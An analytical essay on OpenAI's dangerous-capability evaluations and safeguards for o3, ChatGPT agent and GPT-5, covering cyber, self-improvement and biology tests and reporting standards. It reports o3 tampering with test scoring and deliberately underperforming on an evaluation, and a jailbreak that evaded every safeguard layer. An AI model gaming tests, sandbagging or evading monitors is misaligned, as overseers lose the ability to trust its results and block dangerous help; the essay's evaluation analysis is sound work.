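o1 had solved 13% of the professional challenges in December 2024, on a slightly different set. OpenAI concluded that neither o3 nor o4-mini could "sufficiently succeed" at the professional level. It wrote that it compares these scores with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework", but Version 2 contains no such score. A reader who follows the reference will not find out whether 60% or 95% would have been sufficient.

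OpenAI had been a little more specific in February, when it wrote that deep research met its indicator threshold for medium but not the one for high, even on its "most generous estimate". That estimate included attempts in which the model had found the answers online. So OpenAI evidently had a figure in mind for high, and deep research was under it with scores of 92%, 91% and 70%. o3 scored lower at all three levels, so if OpenAI was still using the same threshold in April, o3 must have been below it too. That supports the finding, but OpenAI left readers to work it out and didn't say whether it had kept the threshold when it rewrote the framework.

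Stein-Perlman's main objection to OpenAI's cybersecurity claim was that deep research had scored 70%, reportedly without internet access. OpenAI's text gives 70% for the launched version with browsing and 47% without it. Stein-Perlman may have meant a research version whose settings OpenAI had adjusted to raise its score without browsing, but the text doesn't include that version's result. If the 70% is the browsing score, it overstates what the model could do. On single attempts, the launched version with browsing solved 29.6% of professional challenges. When OpenAI excluded attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online, the rate fell to 17.7%, within the margin of error of the result without browsing.

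In those figures, the same model solved about 30% of professional challenges with one attempt and 70% with twelve. If every challenge had been equally hard, a 30% chance per attempt would have given a success rate of about 98% over twelve attempts (1 − 0.704¹²). The actual rate was lower because the model solved some challenges easily and others never. It makes sense for OpenAI to report twelve attempts, since a hacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked.

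Stein-Perlman's point still holds after the correction. A score of 59% on professional challenges is not a clear failure, so it can't rule out a dangerous ability. OpenAI had a good argument that a high score might not show a dangerous ability either. Each challenge is a single, well-defined task with a hint, and the player knows there is a weakness to find. Real operations involve long chains of steps, defenses to avoid and a lot of irrelevant information. But that is a reason to rely on a different test, which OpenAI had in April.

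### Tests on simulated networks

In OpenAI's new test, Cyber Range, the model had to plan and carry out a complete operation on a simulated network. The first scenario's network resembled that of a small online retailer. OpenAI made the second scenario smaller and easier, so that a model that failed it would very probably fail the first. OpenAI ran each scenario three ways, giving the model only the goal, the goal with a rough plan, or the goal with part of the code needed to achieve it.

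No model completed either scenario when given only the goal or when given the plan. When given the partial code, o3 and o4-mini completed both with fairly high accuracy. OpenAI concluded that neither model posed a high risk of carrying out operations by itself. It expected later models to do better and had begun building harder scenarios.

This is much better evidence than the capture-the-flag scores. The scenarios are simplified versions of the feared task, the models failed them outright, and readers can guess that OpenAI would have been worried if a model had finished without help. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenAI ran the retailer scenario only 30 times in each condition. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 30 attempts about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰), but an attacker who could try 50 times with that model would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

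OpenAI's record of intermediate steps shows that the models got only a little way into the retailer network without help, which makes an undetected 5% success rate less likely. On the easier scenario, however, which OpenAI described as unrealistic, o4-mini completed every intermediate step unaided and failed only at the last step.

OpenAI also commissioned tests from Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The company used its own challenges, which covered avoiding detection, simulated attacks on networks, and finding and exploiting weaknesses.

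| | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Easy challenges solved | 16 of 19 | 14 of 19 |
| Medium challenges solved | 7 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| Hard challenges solved | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

According to OpenAI's summary, Pattern Labs judged that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular wrote in its own account that the two models "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool". It saw the models do some strategic planning, but they sometimes found a key piece of information and then ignored it.

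Four hard challenges are too few to prove much alone, since a model that could solve half of such challenges would fail all four about 6% of the time. But Pattern Labs had also examined how the models worked, and its findings fit the Cyber Range results. Together they make a reasonable case that o3 was below High in cybersecurity, which the professional challenges could not do.

OpenAI soon replaced its capture-the-flag set with a harder one. It reported in July that models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set and that the scores were not comparable with earlier ones. A pass mark published in April would have lasted only three months, which is a fair practical reason not to publish one, though OpenAI reran o3 and o4-mini on the new set and could have updated a pass mark the same way. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably reach High in cybersecurity, according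 to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

### AI self-improvement

OpenAI gave a clearer explanation in the third category. It wrote that o3 and o4-mini could competently carry out well-specified coding tasks, but that these were much simpler than the work of an autonomous research assistant, and that the models did poorly on more open-ended work. Its results went from short, well-defined tasks to long ones:

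- **Interview questions for OpenAI research engineers:** Both models got nearly all the coding problems right, and OpenAI considered that test saturated. The problems take about an hour.
- **SWE-bench Verified, real software problems:** A helpful-only version of o3 solved 71%, the highest score of any model OpenAI had launched.
- **Code changes originally made by OpenAI employees:** o3 reproduced 44% and o4-mini 39%.
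- **SWE-Lancer, paid freelance software jobs:** All models earned well below the $500,800 available. o4-mini earned $56,375 for writing code, and at most $14,250 for choosing between other people's proposals.
- **PaperBench, reproducing 20 recent AI research papers from scratch:** o4-mini scored 24% and o3 scored 18%, compared with 23% for o1.

The results get worse as the tasks get longer, which supports OpenAI's explanation, and so does METR's evidence. METR tested an earlier checkpoint and estimated that o3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. That was above the trend METR had projected, but OpenAI pointed out that real machine-learning research takes between a month and more than a year. A working month is over 100 times as long as an hour and a half, so o3 could have been much better than it appeared and still been far from High.

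The 44% score is harder to interpret. o3-mini had scored 0% on the same test in January, probably because it misunderstood the tools. Less than three months later, o3 could do almost half of the tasks, which were a kind of work OpenAI had considered necessary for self-improvement. Readers know that 44% is not enough for High, but not whether 50% or 90% would be.

Stein-Perlman also objected that OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although in practice users can make several and choose the best. Google DeepMind had first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. OpenAI had addressed this for SWE-bench Verified, saying that the model, like a human engineer, doesn't see the tests that will check its work and so can't know which of its attempts is right.

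Both arguments have some merit, depending on whether a person can recognize a good result. A hacker who gets into a system knows it immediately. An engineer choosing among five plausible fixes may pick the wrong one, though running the program would often help. PaperBench results take far more work to check, so a single attempt seems closer to realistic use there. Using a single attempt probably lowered o3's results, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between an 18% score and an autonomous researcher.

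Low scores are also reassuring only if the model was trying. METR found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its tasks, and in 5 of 24 runs of one task it successfully tampered with the scoring. METR counted successful cheating as failure. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that o3 sometimes deliberately underperformed on a test built to tempt it to do so, even when nobody had given it a goal. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in its own tests but wrote that it might have missed it. Neither organization thought o3 was likely to cause a catastrophe, but these findings mean that a test designed to rule out an ability needs some evidence that the model did its best. OpenAI didn't report any such evidence for its own tests.

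### Whether the results changed any decisions

In a comment under the June post, Stein-Perlman asked "So what?" and admitted to having no firm answer. Stein-Perlman thought good tests were better than nothing but didn't expect the results to have much effect on how companies trained, released or protected their models, because the companies' safety policies were weak or at least vague. Tests might inform governments instead, though Stein-Perlman doubted that too.

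The o3 release is partial evidence against this view. Although the finding that o3 was below High did not require new safeguards, OpenAI deployed a monitor before the launch that could block answers about biological and chemical threats. Testers had spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous answers and had flagged 309 conversations. In a simulation, the monitor caught all but 4 of them (98.7%). OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not cover attackers who change their approach after being blocked. It relied on human monitoring for those.

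OpenAI also wrote that it was putting more into safeguards because its models were near the threshold, so the biology results apparently influenced its plans. There is no sign that the results affected whether or when it released o3. Under Version 2, a High finding would have had more influence, because it would have made the release conditional on the safeguards. OpenAI first accepted that condition for ChatGPT agent in July.

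Another commenter, M. Y. Zuo, found Stein-Perlman's remark about good tests somewhat circular and asked who decides which tests are good and how they communicate it. Under Version 2, OpenAI makes these decisions, from choosing the tests to judging whether they were sound. Outside researchers later offered a partial alternative in STREAM, a standard for reporting such tests, and checked the o3 card against it.

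## The o3 card checked against a reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) came out in August 2025, four months after OpenAI released o3. It sets out what an AI company should disclose about chemical and biological tests of its models. The name stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". The paper's eight authors included researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, an AI policy research group. They took comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and the AI companies.

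STREAM's corresponding author was Luca Righetti, who had argued in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* that OpenAI's published results did not settle how risky o1-preview was. STREAM draws heavily on an earlier checklist of his, and Righetti and his coauthors thanked Stein-Perlman and Adler for their feedback, so it is not an independent second opinion on OpenAI. But it turns the critics' objections into fixed questions that anyone can ask about any company's report.

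### How the grading works

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. For each criterion, it sets a minimum and lists further information. A report gets one point for providing both, half a point for the minimum alone, and nothing otherwise.

For a human baseline, for example, a report must at least give the number of participants and their qualifications, and for full credit it must also explain how the company recruited them. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives the number and qualifications of the ProtocolQA experts but does not explain how OpenAI recruited them, so it could earn half a point at most.

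STREAM counts only information in the report itself, so it would give OpenAI no credit for the expert scores that Righetti found in a paper by the tests' creators. A company may withhold dangerous details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes that body's statement in the report.

Three of the criteria concern the critics' main complaint:

- The report must state whether a score on each test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. Full credit requires the actual range of scores, a reason for choosing it, and whether the company chose it before testing.
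- The report must give the company's conclusion about risk and what the company did as a result. For full credit, it must explain how much each test contributed.
- The report must state what results would have changed the conclusion. For full credit, it must also disclose whether the company registered these in advance, either publicly or with a credible outside party.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers that show how little text this takes. In one, an imaginary company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert troubleshooting skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence of danger and would lead to more testing. The company explains in one sentence that multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work.

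In another sample, the company lists five conditions and promises to raise its risk rating if at least three hold. One condition is that the model beats the average expert on two or more written tests, and another is that it improves novices' results by at least 30 percentage points. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework leaves out this kind of rule for combining conditions.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could meet every criterion with badly designed tests and a mistaken conclusion, as long as it disclosed enough for readers to notice the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the grades to judge whether a model is safe.

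### How OpenAI scored

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who had all helped write STREAM, applied the standard to three reports from that spring in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*. The reports, for o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed available. All three came out before STREAM, so the grades measure how far normal practice was from the standard, not whether anyone had broken it.

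For o3, two of the authors graded each test separately and recorded the passages that supported each grade. All three then discussed the grades and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them.

OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on making a biological threat. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report, so OpenAI's reporting was not unusually poor.

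These counts include half-met criteria as well as fully met ones. Only eight criteria were fully met for any test in the three reports, so OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA scored at most 9.5 out of 20 on STREAM's points scale (eight full points and three halves), and may have scored as low as 5.5.

OpenAI gave less information about the test that deals more directly with weapons. Withholding some details is reasonable caution, but OpenAI also left out harmless ones, such as the number of long-form questions.

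Reed and colleagues published their grades for each criterion in a spreadsheet. The contents of the o3 card, sorted into STREAM's six groups, show where the main gaps are:

| Group | What the card contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The purpose of each test and the main fear, that novices could create a known threat | Scores that would rule the ability in or out; sample questions |
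| Test construction and grading | The number of questions in two of the four tests; for the long-form questions, a model as grader and an expert to check it | The number of questions in the other two; how often the expert and the grading model agreed |
| Elicitation | Which versions OpenAI tested, and where they refused to answer | The prompts and settings for each test |
| Model performance | Scores in charts, with and without browsing for some models | Confidence intervals for the virology test |
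| Human baselines | Scores for three of the four tests | Who took the virology test; how much time the experts had |
| Interpretation | The finding that o3 was below High, and a forecast that models would cross that line soon | Results that would have changed the finding; how long the advisory group had to consider it |

Reed and colleagues praised OpenAI for explaining very clearly that it had changed ProtocolQA from multiple choice to written answers. OpenAI's forecast also counts in its favor, because under STREAM, companies should predict when a model might reach an important threshold, and few readers could predict this themselves.

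There were seven criteria that no company met for any test. Reed and colleagues singled out three of these: sample questions, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have falsified the conclusion. They acknowledged that companies might have practical reasons for the omissions, such as not wanting to help attackers or reveal commercially valuable methods. But secrecy is a weak excuse for leaving out sample questions, because a company can redact the dangerous parts, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study of GPT-4.

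On falsification, they pointed out that OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally and could share more of them. They accepted that a company might have good reasons to prefer an overall judgment to a fixed rule, but said it could still publish examples of evidence that would suggest a much higher risk than expected, and revise its interpretation if it later learned something new.

### A nine-point improvement that the card missed

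The virology test shows why these details matter. OpenAI had the models pick one correct answer, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. A reader of the card would conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments.

SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must select every correct answer and no wrong ones. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggested that scores in the easier format may have been close to their ceiling, which would have hidden the improvement.

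SecureBio published the recommendation after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI can't be blamed for ignoring it. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. But it disclosed the format without discussing how that choice might affect the scores, and it should have offered some explanation for the identical scores of two models released four months apart.

The human scores make the difference more important. According to Epoch AI, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in the harder format on questions in their own specialties. o3's score was about twice as high. The o3 card gave only the 40% human average in the easier format for comparison.

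### The limits of the comparison

Reed and colleagues cautioned that three reports from a few months in 2025 may not represent the industry, or even the companies concerned. They also noted that other people could grade the same passages differently.

The graders also wrote the standard, which matters more for some findings than for others. Whether an account of elicitation is detailed enough for half a point is a matter of opinion, so graders who had not written the standard would help there. But anyone can check that the o3 card does not say what score would have changed the finding.

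STREAM's first version also covers only benchmarks, not trials with human participants or attempts by experts to draw out dangerous answers. This excludes little of OpenAI's published case for its o3 biology finding, which relied on four written tests. STREAM's authors had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, but Epoch AI found the biology section of the o3 card substantially shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini.

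### Whether the tests measure the risk

In June 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI examined whether the biology tests of eight AI companies gave strong evidence that a model could help an amateur make a weapon.

The most common type of test was the benchmark, defined as a set of closed questions that a computer can grade. Two of the four tests in the o3 card were benchmarks, compared with about 40% of Anthropic's tests and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The advantages of benchmarks are that anyone can compare scores across companies and over time, and that public ones usually come with sample questions.

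Models quickly outgrow these benchmarks. In early 2023, models scored below human experts on most of the public biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. By mid-2025, they scored clearly above the experts on most and were approaching perfect scores. Of the three benchmarks that companies used most often, only SecureBio's virology test still left much room for improvement, and the highest score on it at the time was o3's 43.8%. Ho and Berg considered it by far the most informative of the three, though they thanked several of its creators for feedback. In April 2026, SecureBio ran its knowledge tests on pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which exceeded all the expert human scores.

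A test can be called "saturated" because models outscore experts or because they answer almost every question correctly. Anthropic called the virology test saturated in the first sense, and Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because a score of 44% is far from perfect. Once a model beats the experts, the test can no longer show that it lacks expert knowledge, but until scores approach the maximum, it can still show whether the next model is better.

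Ho and Berg also doubted that some of the tests measured the right thing. The errors planted in ProtocolQA's protocols may not look like real mistakes, and someone following a public protocol could read the correct version. If finding planted errors has little to do with what holds beginners back, o3's failure to match the expert consensus on ProtocolQA is less reassuring, and one version's 43% score is less alarming.

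None of the written tests measures access to an expensive laboratory or physical skill, which skeptics consider a major obstacle to making a weapon. Ho and Berg thought the skeptics might be overstating the importance of physical skill, since expert virologists did not seem to rank it far above the other obstacles. To find out, they wanted harder tests, including laboratory trials with people, perhaps run only every six months because of their cost.

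Even trial results could be disputed. A trial could overstate the danger if its task were too simple or if it supplied equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It could also understate the danger, because participants have less time and determination than a real attacker.

Ho and Berg concluded that existing tests made it plausible that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They found the risk hard to rule out, but did not consider the tests strong evidence for it. This supports Stein-Perlman's cautious claim about o3 more than the bolder one.

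### Weak tests and missing reasons

Critics of the o3 card often complained both that the tests are weak evidence about what a novice could do and that OpenAI did not explain how it got from the tests to its finding. Either complaint could be true without the other, since a company could publish a clear pass mark for a poor test, or run an excellent laboratory trial and never disclose what result would have worried it.

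Epoch AI provides the main support for the complaint about weak tests, which Righetti had already made about the o1-preview tests. Apart from the virology format example, the STREAM comparison offers little evidence on this complaint because, by design, it does not assess the quality of the tests.

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is about missing reasons, and the STREAM comparison directly supports it. An Epoch AI note also supports it, reporting that none of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's or Meta's biology tests came with a clear risk threshold. Righetti gave feedback on that analysis too, so the agreement among these sources is less striking than it looks. But they agree about what OpenAI published, which readers can check.

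The two problems also need different remedies. Better tests take time and money, and the Los Alamos laboratory study was still unpublished when o3 came out. Explaining the existing tests takes a few paragraphs. Stein-Perlman wrote that it "should be easy" for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, and that better elicitation and accountability are more costly.

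Solving only the easier problem would still have left OpenAI with a hard decision. Suppose it had announced that any model scoring above 70% on the easier virology test needed a closer look. o3 scored 59%, so it would not have needed one, even though it improved substantially on the harder format and scored twice as high as the experts. Readers would have known why OpenAI was reassured and could have argued against that conclusion.

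If the available tests can no longer rule out a dangerous ability and better ones are months away, a company can also act as though the ability is present. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution, a decision Epoch AI thought largely justified. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had found that o4-mini was below its High threshold. Epoch's analysts considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4 and the two companies' thresholds similar.

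## The precautionary High for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, July to August 2025

Two months after Anthropic, OpenAI made the same choice. On July 17, 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on the web, and announced that it would treat the model as High in biology and apply the safeguards for that level. On August 7 it did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers. Both times OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High.

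OpenAI had explained its precaution on June 18, in the post where it predicted that coming models would reach High. It admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse. Given the stakes, it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. It also wrote that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, but not an absolute one. Until January it had relied on a related barrier, hands-on laboratory skill, to explain why its models were not high-risk.

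OpenAI promised in the same post not to release a High model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risk. That could mean delaying a release, limiting who could use the model or turning off features, "even if it disappoints users". Johannes Heidecke told Axios that the safeguards would need "near perfection" and that people would have to quickly catch whatever got past the automated systems.

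### A small step up from o3

ChatGPT agent belongs to the same family of models as o3 and combines deep research with tools for operating a web browser and running code. OpenAI's brief argument for the rating, in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), was that earlier models were already on the cusp of High and this one was slightly better. OpenAI argued that recent gains might each look minor but could add up until a model crosses the threshold.

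That is a good reason not to judge each model only against the one before it, but it applies only if there was a gain, and OpenAI's written tests hardly show one. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions. It scored highest on the written-answer version of ProtocolQA but still fell below the median expert's 42%. On Gryphon's troubleshooting test, it scored between the 80th percentile of experts and their consensus, as o3 had.

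The evidence that ChatGPT agent improved on o3 came from eight members of SecureBio who tried a helpful-only version. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on tasks that involve finding and combining many sources. They also gave it ten questions from World-Class Biology, SecureBio's test of knowledge that few scientists have. They chose questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If the ten questions were equally hard, a model with o3's average would get four or more right about 5% of the time. The gain is probably real, but SecureBio had picked questions on which a model that searches well should improve. On two other tests the agent scored below o3, apparently because its behavior changed during the testing and it began answering after one short step of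 reasoning.

OpenAI also had seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only model. On average, they rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could substantially help graduate students, as well as researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. They were more doubtful about beginners, such as undergraduates who know some biology, because they would still need practical skills and judgment, and the model made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. The experts saw the real threat in a resourceful, persistent novice.

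An undergraduate who knows some biology is almost exactly the person in OpenAI's definition of High. The experts said, roughly, that the model would not be enough for most such people but might be for a determined one. OpenAI could have used that answer to justify either rating. In February, OpenAI had reported a similar opinion about deep research, that it would not fully enable the average novice, and had rated it medium.

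OpenAI staff defended the new rating as a judgment about acceptable risk. According to Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, acknowledged that he could not say for sure that the model could enable a novice, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". Keren Gu, a safety researcher there, made the same point. In a thread that Mowshowitz reproduced in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, Barak also disputed the view that models only provide information that a search would turn up.

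In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's decision as an example to other developers because the company had acted without definitive evidence.

### GPT-5's scores beside o3's

The gain that justified precaution in July is missing from GPT-5's biology results. SecureBio ran its question sets ten times on gpt-5-thinking and compared it with o3. The averages appear in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

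| SecureBio's test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 | gpt-5-thinking, helpful-only | o3, helpful-only | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 37.7% | Not reported | 22.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text-only questions | 46.0% | 44.8% | 40.6% | 40.4% | Not reported |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 46.0% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 48.2% | 41.1% | 32.4% |
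| World-Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.3% | Not reported |

The launch version of gpt-5-thinking beat o3's in two rows and lost in three. On average, o3 was ahead by about a third of a percentage point. SecureBio's staff also questioned the helpful-only models by hand and found them broadly similar.

OpenAI uses helpful-only versions, which lack safety training, to measure a model's full ability, but their scores can understate it. In the table, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored 11 points lower on the pathogen test than the launch version, although SecureBio saw few or no refusals on these tests. Removing the refusals may have reduced the model's ability, or the two versions, dated about two weeks apart, may have differed in other ways.

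OpenAI's own tests show the same lack of movement:

| OpenAI's test | Human baseline | gpt-5-thinking and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of making a biological threat | None | Helpful-only versions of both seemed able to put together information on all five stages |
| SecureBio virology troubleshooting, now in the harder format | Median expert: 22.1% | Both above |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | Median expert: 42%; consensus: 54% | Both below both baselines |
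| Gryphon tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th percentile of experts: 63%; consensus: 80% | Both between the two baselines, with o3 the highest of all models |
| TroubleshootingBench | 80th percentile of experts: 36.4% | gpt-5-thinking the highest of all models, one point above o3 |

For TroubleshootingBench, a new test, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and to plant three realistic errors in each. Because the procedures were not online, a model could not have memorized the answers. Twelve other experts took the test, and OpenAI said it used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as an "indicative threshold".

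For at least one test, OpenAI provided what critics had been asking for: a numerical threshold and an explanation of where it came from. The threshold is fragile, since with twelve people the 80th percentile depends on the scores of about two of them. OpenAI also did not say what would follow from crossing it. Its commentary mentions only the one-point lead over o3, which is between one and two questions out of 156, and the comparison with the threshold appears only in a chart.

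Even GPT-4o, which OpenAI rated low risk, had scored above the 80th percentile on Gryphon's test. Either that percentile means something different on the two tests, or a model can cross such a threshold without much consequence.

The published results therefore can't explain why OpenAI found o3 below High in April and treated GPT-5 as High in August. OpenAI didn't really argue that they could. It wrote that gpt-5-thinking "remains on the cusp" of the threshold, the phrase it had used for models it rated below High. It said it was treating the model as High mainly so that it would be ready for future updates. Keeping the rating it had given ChatGPT agent three weeks earlier was also the natural choice for a new flagship. Neither card revises o3's rating, and OpenAI labeled o4-mini as not High in a table in the July card.

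### gpt-5-thinking-pro and o3-pro

GPT-5 has a setting called gpt-5-thinking-pro, which uses more computation by working on a question in parallel. OpenAI did not run its general safety tests separately on this setting because it considered the ordinary setting a good stand-in. It did test pro on biology, because the extra computation can raise some scores and the model was near the High threshold.

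In June, OpenAI had released o3-pro, the equivalent setting for o3, without its own system card. It referred readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that OpenAI calls these documents system cards because safety depends on more than the underlying model. Brundage thought that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because the results would be much the same, it should have admitted that. Mowshowitz argued that o3-pro would presumably get different results on the many tests in the o3 card, and that those results belonged on the same charts.

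OpenAI's August reasoning supports the critics. By OpenAI's account, o3 was also close to the High threshold, so a few extra points from the pro setting could have mattered just as much. OpenAI may have run the biology tests on o3-pro internally, but it didn't publish any results. Mowshowitz wanted the company to go further with GPT-5 and make pro the default for every Preparedness test that has no time limit, since the tests should measure what the strongest available version can do.

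In a related complaint, Steven Adler said OpenAI had chosen not to give GPT-5 the worst-case biology fine-tuning it had just given the much weaker gpt-oss, although it had the data to do so. He suggested that this might be one reason OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met the High threshold. Mowshowitz understood why OpenAI ran the test only on open-weight models, but asked it to run the test on GPT-5 before letting customers fine-tune the model.

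Adler's point considerably weakens the phrase "definitive evidence", since a company can lack such evidence either because it looked hard and found nothing or because it did not run the test most likely to produce it.

### What the rating required

Stein-Perlman wrote in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that OpenAI's safeguards had become "load-bearing" for the first time. OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities. It now argued that the model would be safe even if it had them. In August, Stein-Perlman observed that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had changed their arguments in the same way within about three months. Each company now had to prevent extremists from getting dangerous help through its products and from stealing the model's weights.

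Against misuse, OpenAI used several layers of protection:

- **Training.** It trained the models to refuse all help with weapons, and never to give detailed, actionable help with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses.
- **Monitoring.** A fast program picks out conversations about biology. A reasoning model then judges whether an answer is too dangerous to show.
- **Enforcement.** Automated systems and human reviewers look for people trying to make a threat, and OpenAI bans them. In extreme cases it may notify the police.
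- **Repair.** OpenAI offers rewards for jailbreaks that work across many questions, and it promises to fix them quickly.

GPT-5 was also the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered to outside developers. OpenAI asked them to label their end users so that it could trace a dangerous request to a person without cutting off the whole application. Mowshowitz read this as an admission that unlimited, anonymous access was no longer an acceptable risk.

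OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking gave a safe answer to 92.1% of difficult prompts from biologists who were trying to break the rules, compared with 82.9% for o3. It also reported that the program that finds biology conversations caught 96.0% of them, and that the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous answers in a deliberately hard set, including some that an earlier version had missed.

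A monitor that misses 16% of hard cases falls short of the near perfection Heidecke described. OpenAI's answer is that making a weapon would take weeks or months of persistent questioning. If each dangerous answer had an independent 16.2% chance of slipping through, three in a row would do so only about 0.4% of the time, and each one the monitor caught could get the user banned. But the chances aren't independent if someone finds a jailbreak that reliably defeats the monitor. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to nonpublic details of the safeguards, found one that evaded every layer of GPT-5's defenses. OpenAI was still patching that jailbreak when it published the system card, and argued that an outsider developing it would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned.

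Stein-Perlman considered this the weakest part of the case. Users might be able to break the system persistently, and a banned user could open another account, though OpenAI says it takes measures against repeat offenders. Stein-Perlman's overall view of the misuse protections in August was fairly favorable, because OpenAI had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that it was robust, though not a complete argument that the model was safe.

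The security of the model weights was much harder to assess. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for a High model, but Stein-Perlman found only one paragraph about it in the ChatGPT agent card, with no substance. He could not tell whether OpenAI was claiming to meet its High standard. The equivalent passage about GPT-5 lists types of security measures without stating which kinds of attacker they would stop.

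OpenAI required the program that finds biology conversations to catch at least 95% of them, but here too it published no minimum for the reasoning model that makes the harder judgment. Its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk with that model at 83.8%, and neither card indicates whether 70% would also have been sufficient.

### Whether precaution answers the critics

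The precautionary High rating addresses one of the critics' main objections. Righetti and Stein-Perlman had argued that OpenAI's tests could not show that its models lacked dangerous abilities. Once OpenAI treats a model as High, it no longer has to show that, at least for the High threshold, and if it is wrong, it errs on the safer side.

It is also sensible to act on a possibility. In the invented example from the start of this dispute, a model that passes an easy test has about a 21% chance of being dangerous. Suppose that putting safeguards on a harmless model does 1 unit of harm, releasing a dangerous model without them does H units, and the safeguards work. Then they are worth having if 0.21 × H is more than 0.79, that is, if H is more than about 3.8. The catastrophes OpenAI's framework covers would do vastly more harm than wrongly blocking some biology questions.

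This argument also applies to o3. Even if OpenAI had thought there was only a 1% chance that o3 could enable novices, safeguards would have been worthwhile whenever H was above 99. OpenAI put a monitor on o3, but it didn't treat the model as High or accept that the release depended on the safeguards. My best guess, which OpenAI has not confirmed, is that it treated the later models differently because by July it had safeguards it considered good enough. It wrote in June that it had used the launches of models such as o3 to improve its safeguards. Rating o3 High in April might have delayed its release.

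In June, Stein-Perlman had asked what results would change OpenAI's mind. When OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5 as High in August, it did not say what score would have kept the model below High or what finding would let it lift the rating later. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does not give the Safety Advisory Group the option of treating a model as High without finding that it is High, and it has no rule for when to do so or when to stop.

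A company could write such a rule by promising to drop the precaution if a trial of a stated size found that novices with the helpful-only model did no better than novices with only the internet. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it never intends to drop the precaution, since the safeguards already exist and cost little to keep. That would also be a clear policy, but then no one could learn from the rating how models differ. A year later, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in biology, and by then in cybersecurity as well.

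Treating a model as High as a precaution does not show that it is below Critical, the next threshold, which for biology includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI had specialists from Signature Science test ChatGPT agent directly for this capability. They rated no conversation Critical, and found that the model could summarize published work but gave no significant help in designing new, workable threats. The GPT-5 card includes neither a test like this nor an explanation of why the model is below Critical.

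### Cybersecurity and self-improvement

In the other two categories, OpenAI still argued that GPT-5 lacked the dangerous ability, so the older criticisms apply in full.

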